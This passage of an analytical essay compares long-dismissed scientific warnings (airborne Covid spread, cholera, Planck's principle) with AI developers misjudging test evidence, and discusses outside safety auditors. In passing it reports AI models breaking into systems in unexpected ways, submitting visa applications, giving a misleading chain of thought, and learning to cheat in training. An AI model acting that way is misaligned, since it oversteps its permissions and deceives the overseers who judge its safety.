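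*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* traces the WHO's retreat from its denial of airborne spread. The WHO first conceded that such spread was possible but unlikely. In November 2020 it began to recommend ventilation without explaining why, although ventilation only helps against something in the air. It acknowledged that aerosols were important on 30 April 2021, thirteen months after its denial, and said clearly on one web page that December that the virus was airborne. The main US public health agency accepted airborne spread in a September 2020 web post, removed the post three days later, and acknowledged airborne spread again in May 2021.

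The same history traces this resistance to the defeat of miasma theory. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin was trying to convince people that contact and droplets spread disease, but many still believed in bad air. He declared airborne transmission very unlikely. His view prevailed, and for five decades experts thought air played little or no part in any major respiratory disease. In 1962 researchers demonstrated that tuberculosis was airborne. Even then, experts accepted as airborne only the few diseases that clearly spread to people in other rooms.

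Close contact played a role here similar to that of low ground in Farr's London. Aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so infection at close range looks the same whether droplets or aerosols caused it. Supporters of droplet theory could therefore attribute all such cases to droplets.

The link from Chapin to the officials of 2020 is an inference. Several of the paper's 23 authors had argued publicly for airborne spread. The delay also has simpler explanations, such as a shortage of good masks and the cost of ventilation, which the paper accepts may have contributed. The paper also repeats the legend that removing the Broad Street pump handle halted the epidemic.

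On most of the nine conditions, the dispute resembles both the cholera cases and the break-ins. Droplet theory could explain the early evidence, and the people judging that evidence believed the theory and had reputations to lose. But the remedies differed, since aerosols call for ventilation and close-fitting masks, while droplets call for plastic screens and clean surfaces. New outbreaks also produced evidence every week, and researchers published much of it immediately. If the difference in remedies and the wait for new evidence determined how long a dismissal lasts, this one should have ended in weeks. It lasted more than a year, so the list of conditions is incomplete.

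Greenhalgh suggests it might be medicine's practice of ranking randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, above other evidence. An influential review of face masks, which was being updated when the pandemic began, excluded all evidence except 14 such trials. Only one was about masks worn by the public, and it studied a different disease. The review found no firm evidence that masks worked. A Danish trial then found no significant difference between people with and without masks, but it had only about a tenth of the participants it needed, lasted a month, and didn't test whether masks protected other people. Some commentators treated it as proof that masks were useless.

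Under such a rule, evidence can accumulate every week and still not count. Greenhalgh credits the rule with saving many lives through trials of drugs and vaccines, but she objects to using it for a cheap precaution with little risk. She is a party to the dispute, having co-written both a review that favoured masks and the history that blames Chapin. Still, her point fits an AI case that the original list explained poorly, in which OpenAI treated its testers' impressions of GPT-4o as a lower kind of evidence.

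British hospitals followed a similar course. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concluded that the first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact and did not consider how far aerosols also spread it. GMHC and the Hazards Campaign (2026), which campaign for safer workplaces, say the assumption of droplet spread stayed in official guidance for more than fifteen months. Barry Jones, a doctor who campaigned on the issue, told the inquiry (2024) that a group set up by the government's scientific advisers had warned on 14 April 2020 that aerosols were the likely route, and that nobody acted on the warning. If he is right, the British authorities had the right answer in their files, as the General Board of Health did in 1855. The inquiry recommends broadening the membership of the body that writes the guidance.

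### What happens when leading scientists die

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in American medical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They then used an algorithm that matches papers by content to find the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked.

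The study used difference-in-differences to compare subfields whose leading scientists had died with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. It measured how output changed in each group after the death, or after the matching date in the comparison group.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By the dead scientist's collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
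| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of all papers | +38% |

The extra papers came mostly from people who had worked in other areas, not from the dead scientist's rivals. Few of the 452 scientists could have used control over grants or journals to keep them out. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a highly cited scientist, and by about 4 per cent after the death of a less cited one. Where more of the dead scientist's collaborators had served on funding panels, there was no clear growth. These last comparisons are correlations, since the subfields may have differed in other ways.

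The study's findings are narrower than Planck's claim, although it is often cited in support of him. The newcomers drew on different earlier work but didn't usually overturn what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than beginners.

The cholera dispute fits that earlier research better than it fits Planck. Farr was 58 when he became one of the first leading figures to blame East London's water, and many younger medical officers disagreed with him. Snow's own death probably mattered more than any other. He died at 45, so the theory had lost its best advocate eight years before the epidemic that tested it again.

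### What outside auditors could change

Six AI companies have now promised to bring in outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December the White House announced dates for it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
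- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what they did in the break-ins.

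The government has also asked developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the White House task force's first action to another Anthropic test, in which a model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

Audits could let someone other than the developer see and judge the evidence. An auditor with access to full transcripts might have questioned Anthropic's July reading before the company did. Auditors could also ask the developer, before a test, what result would change its mind. None of the three developers' reports that Reed and colleagues studied in 2025 included such a statement, and having one in writing would make it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards. Regular audits could also shorten the wait between tests.

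Auditors will find it harder to remove the commercial interest, because the company they judge also hires them. Government testers don't have that problem, but they may have others. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

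The 1855 committee had no commercial interest and still reached the wrong conclusion, because nobody on it started from a different view of the disease. An auditor who shares a developer's assumptions could make the same mistake. An auditor who trusted the chain of thought, as Anthropic's analysts did in July, would also have excused Mythos 5. The British inquiry advised broadening the membership of the body that writes infection guidance, which addresses this problem more directly than a rule about who pays.

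### Cases chosen by their outcome

Most of these cases are well known because the dismissed warnings turned out to be right. Writers on resistance to new ideas often pair Snow with Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues rejected him after he showed in Vienna in 1847 that handwashing prevented deaths in childbirth. They seldom mention the Bristol microscopists, whose colleagues were right to reject them just as firmly.

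Studying only findings that were long dismissed can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose that 100 new findings are correct, and that 40 are dismissed for a long time while 60 are quickly accepted. Suppose also that the first evidence was defective for 32 of the 40 and 48 of the 60. Someone who studies only the 40 will find defective evidence in 80 per cent of cases and may blame the defects for the dismissals. But 32 of the 80 findings with defective evidence were long dismissed, as were 8 of the 20 without it, which is 40 per cent of each group. Snow's count of the Broad Street dead had the same weakness, because it left out the people who survived.

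The AI cases have the opposite bias. Developers both judge the evidence and sell the product, and outsiders learn about most mistaken judgments only when the developer admits them. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own errors, but a dismissal still going on inside a company would leave no such account. The short durations in the table may therefore reflect which cases become public more than how quickly developers correct themselves.

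The AI cases are also recent. The oldest dates from April 2025, about twenty months ago. Twenty months after Snow's first pamphlet, in the spring of 1851, Farr hadn't yet published his report on the 1849 epidemic.

A fairer test would start with the warnings instead of the outcomes. Developers could log every concern a tester raised before a release, along with what they decided and why, and an auditor could check a year or two later which concerns had proved right. The test would then cover false alarms and warnings that developers heeded at once. In August 2026, Anthropic described a warning it had heeded. In February it had noticed signs that a model was learning to cheat, and it threw away three days of training.
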